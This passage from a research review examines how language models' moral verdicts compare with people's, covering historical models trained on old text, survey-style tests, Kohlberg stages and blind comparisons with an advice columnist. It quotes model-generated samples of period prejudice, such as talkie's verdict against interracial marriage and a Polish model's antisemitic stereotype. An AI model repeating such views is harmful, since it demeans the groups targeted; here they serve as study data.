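| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version |

Talkie's makers, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, ended its training text at the close of 1930 because works published up to then are out of copyright in the United States. They also trained a modern twin on web pages, with the same design and the same amount of computation. Any difference between their moral views should therefore come from the text.

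Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM from English text published between 1700 and 1913. Göttlich and colleagues built Ranke-4B at the University of Zurich. They write that models like theirs reproduce a period's moral judgments more reliably than modern models instructed to answer as if they were in the past. Ranke-4B comes in versions with different cutoff dates, so researchers can ask every version the same question and see when the answer changes.

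All of these models are weak by current standards. Luo and colleagues found that the base version of talkie scored 55.8% and TypewriterLM 43.3% on a set of easy school science questions, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model with fewer parameters than either, scored 77.4%. If talkie fails to reach a better moral view than the people who wrote its training text held, it may be because talkie reasons badly. A stronger model trained on the same text might succeed.

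### How later opinions can leak in

It is hard to keep modern text out of a corpus of old text. Libraries sometimes record the wrong date for a modern document, and editors add introductions and footnotes to old books. Levine and colleagues filtered their corpus for anachronistic phrases, but their model, talkie, can still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

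These leaks are probably small. Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and measured the probability each model assigned to a description of each event. Historical models assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoff dates, while the probabilities from Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, changed little across the whole period.

Post-training can also introduce modern influences. To make talkie better at following instructions, its makers had one version of Claude grade its answers, then trained it on conversations between talkie and another version of Claude. They concede that this inevitably shapes talkie's behaviour in anachronistic ways. After post-training, an earlier, smaller talkie wrote in numbered lists, like a modern website. Luo and colleagues were stricter, limiting every answer in their post-training examples to words from a particular passage written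 before 1914, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". But they used Claude to write the questions for their first thousand examples.

Leaks of later moral views are harder to detect than leaks of later facts. If talkie mentions the United Nations, it must have learned about it from something written after 1930. But if it condemns caning, it could have learned that from a 1920s reformer, a 1960s editor's footnote, or Claude's grading. Leaks mostly make a model's views more modern, so they can explain a surprisingly enlightened answer but not a surprisingly backward one.

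### Twelve unfinished sentences

*Time Machine Experiments*, by Hiromu Yakura and colleagues, compares talkie's moral verdicts with those of a current model. The researchers took eight questions from Gallup and four from the General Social Survey, both long-running American opinion surveys, and turned each into an unfinished sentence, such as "Striking or spanking a child who misbehaves is". Others were about contraception, the death penalty, abortion, sex before marriage, and women in high political office.

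They first asked the model to complete the sentence with a one-word judgment, then gave it that word and asked for a reason in at most twelve words. They repeated this 25 times for each sentence at a temperature of 1 and kept one answer from the side the model took most often. They used the same method with GPT-5.5, an OpenAI assistant, but required it to choose a side because in 94 of 300 initial draws it had commented on the question without taking one.

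The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve sentences. Talkie completed the one about interracial marriage with "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". It called spanking justifiable because it keeps the child from doing worse. In the study's main experiment, 240 people each talked to one of the two models. Those who talked to talkie became less inclined to believe that people were more moral a century ago.

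The ten disagreements don't mean that talkie and GPT-5.5 would disagree on most moral questions. Yakura and colleagues wanted contested subjects, and they chose their candidates from the General Social Survey partly by how much American opinion had changed since the survey first covered them. The two models would probably have agreed on a sentence about betraying a friend.

We also can't attribute the whole difference to the training text, because GPT-5.5 is a much more capable model with its own post-training. It is unclear which version of talkie produced the answers, since the paper describes the model as instruction-tuned in one place and not in another. If it was the chat version, some of its opinions may come from etiquette manuals or from Claude. Yakura and colleagues note that talkie's modern twin would allow a closer comparison.

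They also compared talkie's answers with the oldest available surveys, and talkie matched the majority answer on five of the eight Gallup questions. Coin tosses would match at least five 36% of the time, so this is weak evidence that talkie expresses the average view of its period. The surveys are also too late to measure opinion in that period, since Gallup only began polling in 1935 and first asked some of these questions in the 1960s. Much of talkie's text is older than 1930 (its median answer to "what year is it?" was around 1860). A mismatch could mean that opinion had changed by the time of the survey, that published authors disagreed with the public, or that talkie represents its corpus badly.

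### What the most common verdict hides

Keeping the most common of 25 verdicts removes minority views, much as sampling at a temperature near 0 does. In the earlier example with 5% reformers, a perfect predictor condemns the practice 14% of the time. It would condemn the practice three or four times in 25 draws on average, but condemnation would be the most common verdict in only about one of every 100,000 sets of 25 draws. Rarer views may not appear at all. A view that the model expresses 1% of the time has a 78% chance of being absent from all 25 draws.

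Talkie gave answers on both sides of two subjects, euthanasia and the physical discipline of children. Its recorded answer is that spanking is justifiable, but it sometimes gave the opposite answer. Next-token prediction should produce this variation when authors disagree. Talkie could therefore express a view against hitting children without any special prompt, but this doesn't show that it had learned the reasoning behind that view.

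The procedure also made it harder for talkie to reach a new conclusion, because it had to give its verdict before its reason. A model is more likely to extend a principle to a new case if it can work through the principle first. Participants had a chance to prompt this reasoning when they chatted freely with talkie, and many pointed out that it endorsed equality in the abstract but judged particular groups differently. The study doesn't show whether talkie ever changed its verdict in response, because it measured changes in the participants' beliefs and not in the model's.

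The study's prompts included no reformer's writing, so the results are weak evidence about the best answers talkie can give. A researcher could start the prompt with several pages from a reformer's pamphlet against a practice and, in separate runs, with several pages defending it. Talkie's verdict on that practice should change, but copying could explain the change. A better test would ask about a different practice that the reformer never mentioned. If the reformer's pages against caning also made talkie more likely to condemn flogging in prisons, it would probably have learned something about how reformers think. That condemnation would count as a minority view only if it appeared in the corpus less often than the opposite view.

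In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) run a similar test that isn't specifically about morality. They point out that people in 1876 disagreed as much as people do now, so there was no single Victorian view for a model to give. Their 866 questions come from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930, and each specifies the kind of source the answer should resemble. For one question, the model has to say how central Thomas Macaulay, a British official, was to the rise of Western education in India, as the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have in 1922. In the correct answer, Basu gives much of the credit to Indians, who had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's famous memorandum. One of the wrong answers, from an 1882 colonial government report, credits Macaulay.

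On the questions that ask for a short passage in a particular writer's or publication's voice, the base version of talkie gave the real answer the highest probability 24.9% of the time, compared with 13.6% for its modern twin, so training on old text clearly helps. But each question had three to seven wrong answers, so guessing would score between 12.5% and 25%. Some wrong answers also came from modern sources, and a historical model can assign a low probability to those because of their style alone. When the models had to write their own answers, the historical ones did worse than commercial models. There is therefore little evidence yet that talkie can write from a particular dissenter's point of view, and a dissenter's reasoning is harder to reproduce than a short passage.

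Prompts can also bring out the worst views of a period. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trained small models on Polish text from before 1918 and gave two of them the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia". Both continued it as a newspaper column. The smaller model produced a stock antisemitic figure of the time, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one wrote what looked like population statistics but contradicted itself, giving the number of foreign Jews in the same province as 700,000 and, three lines away, as 82,000. After a neutral opening, "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model wrote a birth notice. These are single samples, but they fit the account of conditioning given earlier. People who wrote about a "Jewish question" usually thought that Jews were a problem, so the phrase in the prompt makes a hostile author more likely.

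### Adapting modern models to older centuries

Training a model from scratch on old text takes a lot of text, and little survives from before 1700. *ProgressGym*, a 2024 project on AI and moral progress, instead started with Llama 3 models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which had already learned from modern text. For each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, it trained a separate copy of each model on writing from that century.

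The study summarised each model's values in 19 numbers, based on its answers to about 5,100 questions. Some questions were dilemmas that made the model choose between moral rules, such as rules against deception and against causing pain. Others measured how much weight the model gave considerations such as authority and purity.

In a test called PG-Predict, an AI system learned from the preferences of each century's model in turn and was scored on how close its values were to those of later centuries. The simplest method trained the system to match the century it had reached. Other methods projected past changes in preferences forward and trained it on the projection.

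| Best score on PG-Predict | Trained with a separate reward model | Trained directly on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the current century | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Projecting past changes forward | 29.5 | 31.3 |

Projection helped a lot with one kind of training and hurt slightly with the other, and matching the current century scored highest overall. The researchers call these results exploratory and acknowledge that their models reflect historical changes in values only to a limited extent. This may explain why matching did so well. If the models for neighbouring centuries have nearly the same values, a system that matches the current one will already be close to the next.

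The scoring also treats closeness to later centuries as progress, so it can't distinguish a system that has found better values from one that has predicted a change for the worse. Since Llama 3 had already learned from modern text, even the eighteenth-century model started with information about how the debate over slavery ended.

Further training doesn't fully remove that kind of hindsight. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on prose from 1905 to 1914, then showed experts four answers to a question, one of them a real passage from the period. The experts picked the real passage 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time. Two models without this training fooled them much less often. When the researchers only showed GPT-4o examples of old prose, a program that estimates when a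 text was written dated most of the model's output to the twenty-first century.

Models adapted to a period's texts pick up some of its assumptions. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules"* (2025) adapted models to 593 works of fiction published between 1950 and 2019, one decade at a time. The share of women in leadership roles in the models' responses rose from 8% for the 1950s to 22% for the 2010s. But this share measures how the models portray society, and a novel can portray an unjust society to criticise it.

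### Whose writing survives

Yakura and colleagues say that a historical model extends what people wrote and libraries preserved, and doesn't represent what people in 1930 believed. For example, almost 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's libraries, and most of the rest comes from the British Library. Transcripts from the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, contain the words of defendants and witnesses, many of them poor, but make up only 0.07% of the text. A separate collection of pamphlets is only about as long as a short novel. Harvard's libraries also hold many books by reformers, but a pupil who hated being caned was much less likely to have a book there than a headmaster who caned pupils.

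The imbalance can grow when people choose which archives to digitise and convert the scanned pages to text. Talkie's makers found that the usual conversion software works well only on simple layouts and clean scans. A model trained on the software's raw output learned 30% as efficiently as one trained on text that people had transcribed, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Conversion is probably less accurate for cheaply printed newspapers and handbills than for well-printed library books. Talkie's makers also used mainly English texts, because they needed to know the sources well enough to check them.

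To counter this, *Chronologic* supplements books chosen at random from the Harvard collection with work by writers the collection under-represents. It adds books by women, the life story of a formerly enslaved man, and books published in English in cities such as Bombay, Dublin and Tokyo. These additions provide a better test of whether a model can represent such people, but they don't change the model's training text.

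A majority view can become a minority view in the surviving text if the people who held it left little writing. In 1860, about 57% of the people in South Carolina were enslaved, and the state had long made it a crime to teach them to write. If all of them thought slavery wrong, and one in ten free people agreed, then about 61% of the state's population thought slavery wrong. But if enslaved people wrote only one in every thousand surviving words, and free people on each side wrote the rest in proportion to their numbers, only about 10% of the text would express that view. A model that matched this text perfectly would express acceptance of slavery about nine times in ten, and every time at a temperature near 0. The moral view it expressed would then be worse than that of the average person in the state.

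## Do today's models give the average human moral answer?

Researchers can put the same moral questions to a current model and to living people, whereas they can no longer survey the public of 1930. Their studies measure how far the two sets of answers differ, not which is better. Almost all of the models they test are assistants, so either next-token prediction or post-training could explain a match or mismatch with people.

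### A correlation of 0.95

Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), compared people's average moral ratings of 464 short scenarios with ratings from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI assistant. The scenarios included yelling at a server and saving someone from an oncoming car, and the ratings ran from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral). After the model was given 16 rated examples, its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's. In one of the five sets of scenarios, the correlation was above 0.93 for men, for women and for each age group.

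The reported mismatches involve competing loyalties. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 didn't. It also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

A correlation this high is fairly easy to get when most scenarios are clearly good or clearly bad. Another team later reused 30 of these scenarios. On those 30, a rater who gave 4 to every good act and −4 to every bad one would have a correlation of 0.99 with people's average ratings. Correlation also ignores constant differences, so a model that rated every act one point too low would still have a correlation of 1.

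Matthew Grizzard's team compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with the average ratings of 940 people, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). The correlations were high again, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

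### When one letter changes the meaning

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) reworded 30 of the scenarios, keeping most of the words but changing the meaning. They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded versions, and had four models rate both. The table shows average ratings from people and from GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI assistant.

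| Scenario and change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Closing the elevator door on an elderly neighbour → mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |

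On the original wording, all four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. On the new wording, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. When the wording changed, people's average rating of a scenario moved by 2.20 points, while the models' ratings moved by 0.42 to 1.25 points. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 further trained on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments, did no better than Llama itself.

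Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalize to similar strings of words and not to similar meanings. But human text continues differently after "shame" than after "shave", so a model that overlooks the difference is predicting badly. These errors therefore show how far the four models fell short of good prediction, not what good prediction would lead to.

In a reply, *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that many of the reworded scenarios make little sense, such as one in which somebody rescues a tree from an injured kitten. They wrote 72 new versions, varying how much harm or help an act caused, how vulnerable the victim was and whether the act was intentional. They had 727 Americans rate these and the 72 originals. On the new versions, four models' ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.89 to 0.95. The best model,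 GPT-5, reached 0.97 over all 144 scenarios.

Both studies tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, so newer models don't explain the better result. The model's correlation on reworded scenarios was 0.46 in one study and at least 0.89 in the other. Differences between the scenarios probably explain most of the gap. People's average ratings were between −2 and 2 for 28 of Schröder's 30 reworded scenarios, so a model couldn't do well just by telling good acts from bad ones. Some of those scenarios are silly, but the one about a campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners is clear. Models seem to track the human average well in ordinary cases but miss some unusual twists.

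They also do less well on questions that divide societies. Dillion, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 estimate average answers to 36 survey questions about family and gender roles in 32 countries. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.60 with the real averages. They were among the closest for the United States and furthest off for Japan. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study with a similar pattern, in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western countries and underestimated those of others. A model that matches an American average may therefore be far from the average human.

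### Loyalty, authority and motives

Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped develop, divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. American liberals tend to put the most weight on care and fairness, while conservatives tend to weight the concerns more equally. Researchers measure these weights with short descriptions of wrongdoing, such as an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year (loyalty) or a girl taking the car after her curfew against her father's orders (authority).

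Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 assistants from six developers rate 116 such descriptions from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). The human ratings, published in 2015, came from a nationally representative American sample. The models ranked the wrongs in roughly the same order as people, but on average they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more wrong than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less wrong. The largest gap was on loyalty, especially for OpenAI's models.

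For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings than the smaller and earlier ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that better prediction brings a model closer to the average person. But the human sample predates some of the models by ten years, and Kirgis calls the results preliminary.

Other tests don't show the same trend. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* used the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a driverless car should spare when it can't save everybody. It measured how far each model's preferences were from people's, with 0 meaning no difference. GPT-3.5 was at 0.8 to 0.9, a GPT-4 model from January 2024 was at 0.6, and most of the newer GPT-4o and o1 models were at 0.9 to 1.0. So OpenAI's models moved closer to people and then away again, while Anthropic's Claude models didn't move steadily in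 either direction.

A model can also differ from the American public without differing from its training text, since people who write a lot may care less about loyalty than people who don't.

A model may give the usual moral verdict on an act but attribute different motives to the person who did it. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) asked people and five models about a doctor who either reported fraudulent billing or kept quiet about it. Both people and models generally thought better of the doctor who reported it. On a six-point scale, however, people rated the doctor's desire to help others almost the same in both cases (a change of −0.01 with reporting), while the models' ratings were 0.65 to 3.52 points higher when the doctor reported the fraud. People also suspected more hostility towards colleagues when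 the doctor reported it, but the models mostly didn't.

### Kohlberg's stages

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg classified moral reasoning by the kind of reason a person gives, not by the choice they defend. So a schoolmaster who refuses to cane a pupil could give a reason at any of his six stages. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) used these stages in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* to classify more than 600 responses from 13 models to six well-known dilemmas, such as whether to steal food.

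| Stage | A schoolmaster's reason for not caning | Models' responses | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Avoiding punishment | The school might dismiss me | 0% | 5% |
| 2. Self-interest | The parents will pay me for extra lessons | 1% | 10% |
| 3. Approval | My colleagues would think me cruel | 3% | 15% |
| 4. Rules and order | The school rules forbid it | 10% | 50% |
| 5. Rights and fair agreements | Any fair set of rules would protect pupils from it | 55% | 15% |
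| 6. Universal principles | Nobody may degrade another human being | 31% | 5% |

The two highest stages accounted for 86% of the models' responses but only about 20% of people's. The average stage was 5.20 when the researchers asked directly, 5.48 when they asked for step-by-step reasoning and 5.61 when they told the model to answer as a moral philosopher, but these differences weren't statistically significant.

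A higher stage doesn't mean a better moral view. For example, a defender of caning could argue at stage 5 that parents freely accept the practice when they choose the school. Kohlberg developed the stages from interviews with American boys, and the psychologist Carol Gilligan objected that they rank abstract justice above care for particular people. The comparison between models and people may also be unfair, because most people answer out loud and on the spot, whereas much of a model's training text on such dilemmas comes from textbooks and essays that use the language of rights and principles.

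The numbers also have problems. Kasat and colleagues give only rough percentages for people and base them partly on the Moral Machine, which didn't measure Kohlberg's stages. They report the difference between models and people on a scale from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). One chart shows differences from 0.20 to 0.76 across models, but another shows every model above 0.60, with an average of 0.71. The overall percentages in the table give a difference of about 0.36. They also imply an average stage of 5.12, which is lower than the average reported for any of the three prompts.

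Language models classified the answers, and nobody checked their classifications against human raters. Three judge models gave similar average stages, between 5.35 and 5.47, but all three had also been post-trained and could overrate the same phrases. The broad finding that assistants mostly talk about rights and principles when given a dilemma would probably hold with better measurement, but the exact size of the gap between assistants and people might change.

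Kasat and colleagues also report that some models gave reasons at stage 5 or 6 for choices that fitted stage 3 or 4. GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B had the largest mismatches. If a model appeals to human dignity and then recommends whatever the rules require, its stated reasons may have little to do with its choice. But the finding depends on assigning stages to choices, which is questionable because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people at every stage can defend either choice in most of his dilemmas.

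### Less variety than people

A model can match people's average rating and still never express most of the views that went into it.

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, tested for this with 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each dilemma had about 32 verdicts from forum users. They reworded the dilemmas to make them harder to recognize and asked each model for the same number of verdicts at a temperature of 1. They then compared the shares of human and model verdicts that called the behaviour acceptable.

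When nearly all the users agreed, the models mostly agreed with them. When the users split about evenly, the share of GPT verdicts calling the behaviour acceptable differed from the users' share by 0.34 on average. A model that always gave the same verdict would differ by 0.5, and with 32 verdicts each from the model and the users, chance alone would produce a difference of about 0.10. The GPT models varied their answers a little, but far less than the users did, and usually judged the behaviour acceptable. Instructing the models to answer as forum members of particular ages and genders didn't reduce the difference.

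The models' reasons were less varied too. Their ten most common values, such as autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common values. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

Other researchers have found much the same thing. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* reports that GPT-3.5 answered some questions about politics and moral philosophy with almost no variation, which made six of 14 planned replications of psychology studies impossible to analyse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that larger models share people's overall preferences in the Moral Machine but express them almost without exception, while people's preferences are less absolute. In Grizzard's study, one model used only nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other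 used 16, while the average human ratings took 57 different values. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because an average over hundreds of people can take many more values than a single rating.

As with the opinion questions described earlier, models often still contain the views missing from their answers. Dillion, Liu and colleagues asked models to rate each scenario 500 times at a temperature of 1, and the spread of the answers poorly matched the spread of human opinion. Asking the models to estimate that spread directly usually worked better. GPT-5 did best when it estimated, at least in part, what share of people would choose each rating.

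Assistants give such uniform answers that they resemble the low-temperature imitator described earlier. Whether they do better than the average person therefore depends on whether most people are right.

A model that gives the same answer every time it is asked a question may still change its answer when the question is presented differently. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) presented the same conflicts to four models in different ways. Minor changes to the text seldom altered the verdict, but telling the story from another point of view often did, and changing the format of the question altered it most. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, describes a study in which models tended to answer "no" more often than "yes". If a model answers "no" to both "Should I report him?" and "Should I keep quiet?", a researcher who asks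 only one of those questions will misjudge how closely it agrees with people.

### Before and after post-training

Next-token prediction alone should not produce such uniform answers, because it trains a model to match the proportions in its corpus. Post-training is the most likely cause. Post-trained models did worse than their base versions in the earlier tests on economic surveys and stated proportions, although neither test was about moral dilemmas.

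It is much less clear why models put less weight on loyalty and authority than Americans do. Kirgis found that models from the same developer gave similar ratings, as we would expect if post-training were responsible. He suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly. But developers also choose their own pretraining data, which could produce the same pattern, and Kirgis says he can't tell from his study which is responsible.

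Dillion, Tandon and colleagues cite research in which GPT models over-represented the opinions of liberal, well-paid and highly educated Americans, while some base models were closer to the opinions of moderate, lower-income and Protestant or Catholic Americans. This suggests that the difference comes from post-training, but the comparison is between different models. A proper test would compare the same model before and after post-training.

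*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* has seven such pairs. In the base models, loyalty was the least distinct of the five moral concerns it examined, so the loyalty gap might begin in pretraining. Post-training then made care more distinct in one Llama model and made all five concerns less distinct in one Qwen model. But these measurements are of the models' internal activations, and a model can represent loyalty clearly and still treat disloyalty as trivial, so they don't show whether the base models' moral verdicts were closer to people's.

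The choice of post-training data can change moral answers a great deal. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) started with a Llama model that had been further trained on texts about compassion, then trained one copy on examples of helpful answers and another on examples of computer code. The copy trained on code scored 32 percentage points higher on a test about the treatment of animals, although neither set of examples was designed to teach anything about animals.

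Other evidence suggests that post-training matters less than this. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) cites research in which base models matched or beat their post-trained versions when they had enough attempts at a problem, and in which post-training mostly changed style. If that holds for ethics, post-training could teach an assistant to talk about rights and dignity while leaving the judgments it learned in pretraining largely unchanged.

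Kasat and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches models to sound like mature moral reasoners without the reasoning to match. As partial support, they say that a Qwen model trained for coding, which presumably received less moral feedback, used fewer moral terms and scored lower. But its average stage was 5.33, higher than the 5.00 of a general-purpose Qwen model of similar size. All 13 models they tested had been through post-training, so the study can't show what post-training added.

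A model's moral judgments and its choices can differ before post-training. *Principled Under Pressure* tested the base version of OLMo-3 on 359 scenarios in which breaking a moral rule would bring some benefit. The model put slightly more probability (0.041 on average) on breaking the rule when asked what to do than when asked what was right. The gap was still 0.024 without the pressure to break the rule, so the wording of the question accounts for much of it.

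A direct test would run Kirgis's 116 descriptions on the versions of a model such as OLMo published at every stage of training. Base models handle rating scales badly, so the researchers would have to write the descriptions as unfinished sentences, like the ones Yakura and colleagues gave talkie, and sample each many times. If the base model were already lenient about disloyalty, the leniency would have come from the corpus or from how the model learned from it. If the leniency appeared only later, next-token prediction wouldn't be the cause. The cause is also uncertain where models agree with people. GPT-3.5 had already been through post-training when its ratings correlated at 0.95 with human averages, so that result can't be attributed to next-token prediction alone.

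## Are models' moral judgments better than people's, or only better written?

Several research teams have asked people to compare moral advice from a model with moral advice from a person, without telling them which was which. The main studies tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024 that are much weaker than current ones.

### Blind comparisons

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, recruited a representative sample of 299 American adults and analysed the answers of 286. Each participant read ten pairs of short passages about whether an act was wrong, such as holding a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. In each pair, a student had written one passage and GPT-4 had written the other. The researchers collected answers from 68 undergraduates and kept the best one on each act, but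 used the first one GPT-4 gave.

Participants preferred GPT-4's passages on seven of ten qualities, including fairness, trustworthiness and virtue. They saw no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. The overall effect was large by the usual standards (r = 0.64), but that figure mostly reflects how consistently people preferred GPT-4's passages, not how strongly. When asked which passage they agreed with, they chose GPT-4's more often than the student's by about 20 percentage points, for example 60% to 40%. Nearly everybody thinks armed robbery is wrong, so participants were often comparing explanations of a judgment they already agreed with.

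Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, ran a similar comparison with a representative sample of Americans, who again preferred the model's justifications. In a second study, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from GPT-4o and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. They rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Ratings for nuance did not differ significantly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. GPT-4o's training text may include some of Appiah's answers, because it overlaps in date with the columns.

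Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, avoided that problem by using 20 columns published after GPT-4's training. In one, a man wonders whether to tell his spouse about a trust fund that pays him $25,000 a month. The researchers showed GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing and told it to answer in the same style and at about the same length. Some raters then scored single answers for usefulness from 1 to 7, while others read both answers and chose one.

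| Raters | Appiah's average score | GPT-4's average score | Chose GPT-4's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 5.05 | 5.06 | 60% |
| Business students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 51% |
| Academics and clergy | 4.94 | 4.92 | 55% |

Only the online participants' preference was statistically significant. A larger follow-up with online participants, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), found a smaller preference. People who didn't know the source chose GPT-4's advice 53.7% of the time. Its average score was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. People who knew the source chose GPT-4's advice 46.8% of the time. A third group, asked whose advice they would want without reading any, chose AI only 27.4% of the time.

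On four of the 20 dilemmas, people who had read the advice chose AI less often than people who hadn't. In those cases Appiah had said clearly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract.

### How much of the preference is style?

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes their result to the way GPT-4 writes. Data from Aharoni and colleagues partly support this. GPT-4's passages were 25% longer on average, even though the researchers had told it to be brief. After participants learned that a chatbot had written half of the passages, 80% of them identified the chatbot's passage in more than half of the pairs. About 70% said the two sources differed in word choice, and the same share mentioned length.

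GPT-4 also lost most of its advantage when it imitated its opponent's style. But that opponent, Appiah, was stronger than the students, so the change can't be attributed to style alone. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their raters judged the advice and the writing together. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, Terwiesch said that someone skilled at persuasion can also persuade people that their moral advice is good.

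People's judgments of a moral justification also depend on who they think wrote it. *A moral Turing test* (2026), whose experiments included the older GPT-3.5, found that participants had no overall preference between justifications written by people and those written by models. Participants agreed more with a justification when they believed a person had written it, regardless of who actually had.

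Still, some of the differences are in the content. In the robbery example, the student wrote that the man had robbed "a hard-working person", though the only detail given about the victim is that he was passing by. GPT-4 wrote that threatening the victim violated his right to safety. Kilov and colleagues suggest separating style from content by having a model rewrite the people's answers, or the reverse, so that raters compare answers in the same style.

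Matching the style wouldn't solve every problem with ratings, because post-training has already taught assistants to produce text that people rate highly. Terwiesch and Meincke suspect that this training made GPT-4 agreeable, and note that average ratings penalize controversial advice. Suppose an advice column in 1900 tells a mother to take her son out of a school that canes. If 30 of 100 readers give this advice a 7 and the other 70 give it a 1, it averages 2.8. Bland advice to talk to the headmaster would score higher if everyone gave it a 5.

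The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a related objection in Scientific American. Appiah thinks long and hard about each dilemma, and a crowd-worker who reads his answer quickly might reject it because they haven't thought about the dilemma as much. The average judgment of such readers isn't obviously more reliable than his.

### Moral reasoning in five steps

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, found that the vast majority of tests use scenarios that highlight the morally relevant facts. Whoever writes the scenario leaves out most of the irrelevant detail of real life and uses words such as "steal" or "lie" that make clear what matters, so a model has much less to work out.

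Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments on this question. In the first, they took 12 scenarios from published research and asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to analyse them in five steps. The models had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why each mattered, reach a conclusion, and say what else they would want to know. Members of the public did the same, and the researchers kept the best of the four to six human responses to each scenario. Then 590 other people compared pairs of responses without knowing who or what had written them.

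The second experiment started from unpublished stories, which the models couldn't have seen in training. GPT-4o rewrote the stories to remove morally loaded words and surround the relevant facts with irrelevant ones, and a moral philosopher chose the best 12. The researchers added responses by professional philosophers, keeping the best one for each story.

| Step | First experiment: models compared with the public | Second experiment: models compared with the public |
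|---|---|---|
| Picking out relevant features | 4 of 6 better | 3 of 6 worse |
| Weighing them | 3 better | 2 worse |
| Explaining why they matter | 1 better | No clear difference |
| Reaching a conclusion | 1 better | No clear difference |
| Noticing missing information | 4 better | 1 better |

The differences were modest. On the first step, an assessor would choose GPT-4o's response over the public's about 58% of the time in the first experiment, and Claude's about 41% of the time in the second. Because the human responses were the best of several, the models might have done better against a typical person's response.

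Kilov and colleagues conclude that tidy scenarios make models look more capable than they are. That is plausible, but the scenarios, the wording and the assessors all changed between experiments. The models may have done well in the first experiment partly because their training data included those scenarios, rather than because the scenarios were tidy.

The philosophers did no better than the public on any of the five steps. Perhaps training in moral philosophy doesn't help much with everyday dilemmas, or perhaps the assessors, who were also members of the public, couldn't recognise a better analysis. Assessors who compared the same two responses agreed with their majority 73% of the time on average, while eight people choosing at random would do so 64% of the time. If the assessors missed what the philosophers did well, they could also have missed what the models did well or badly.

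### A checklist for each dilemma

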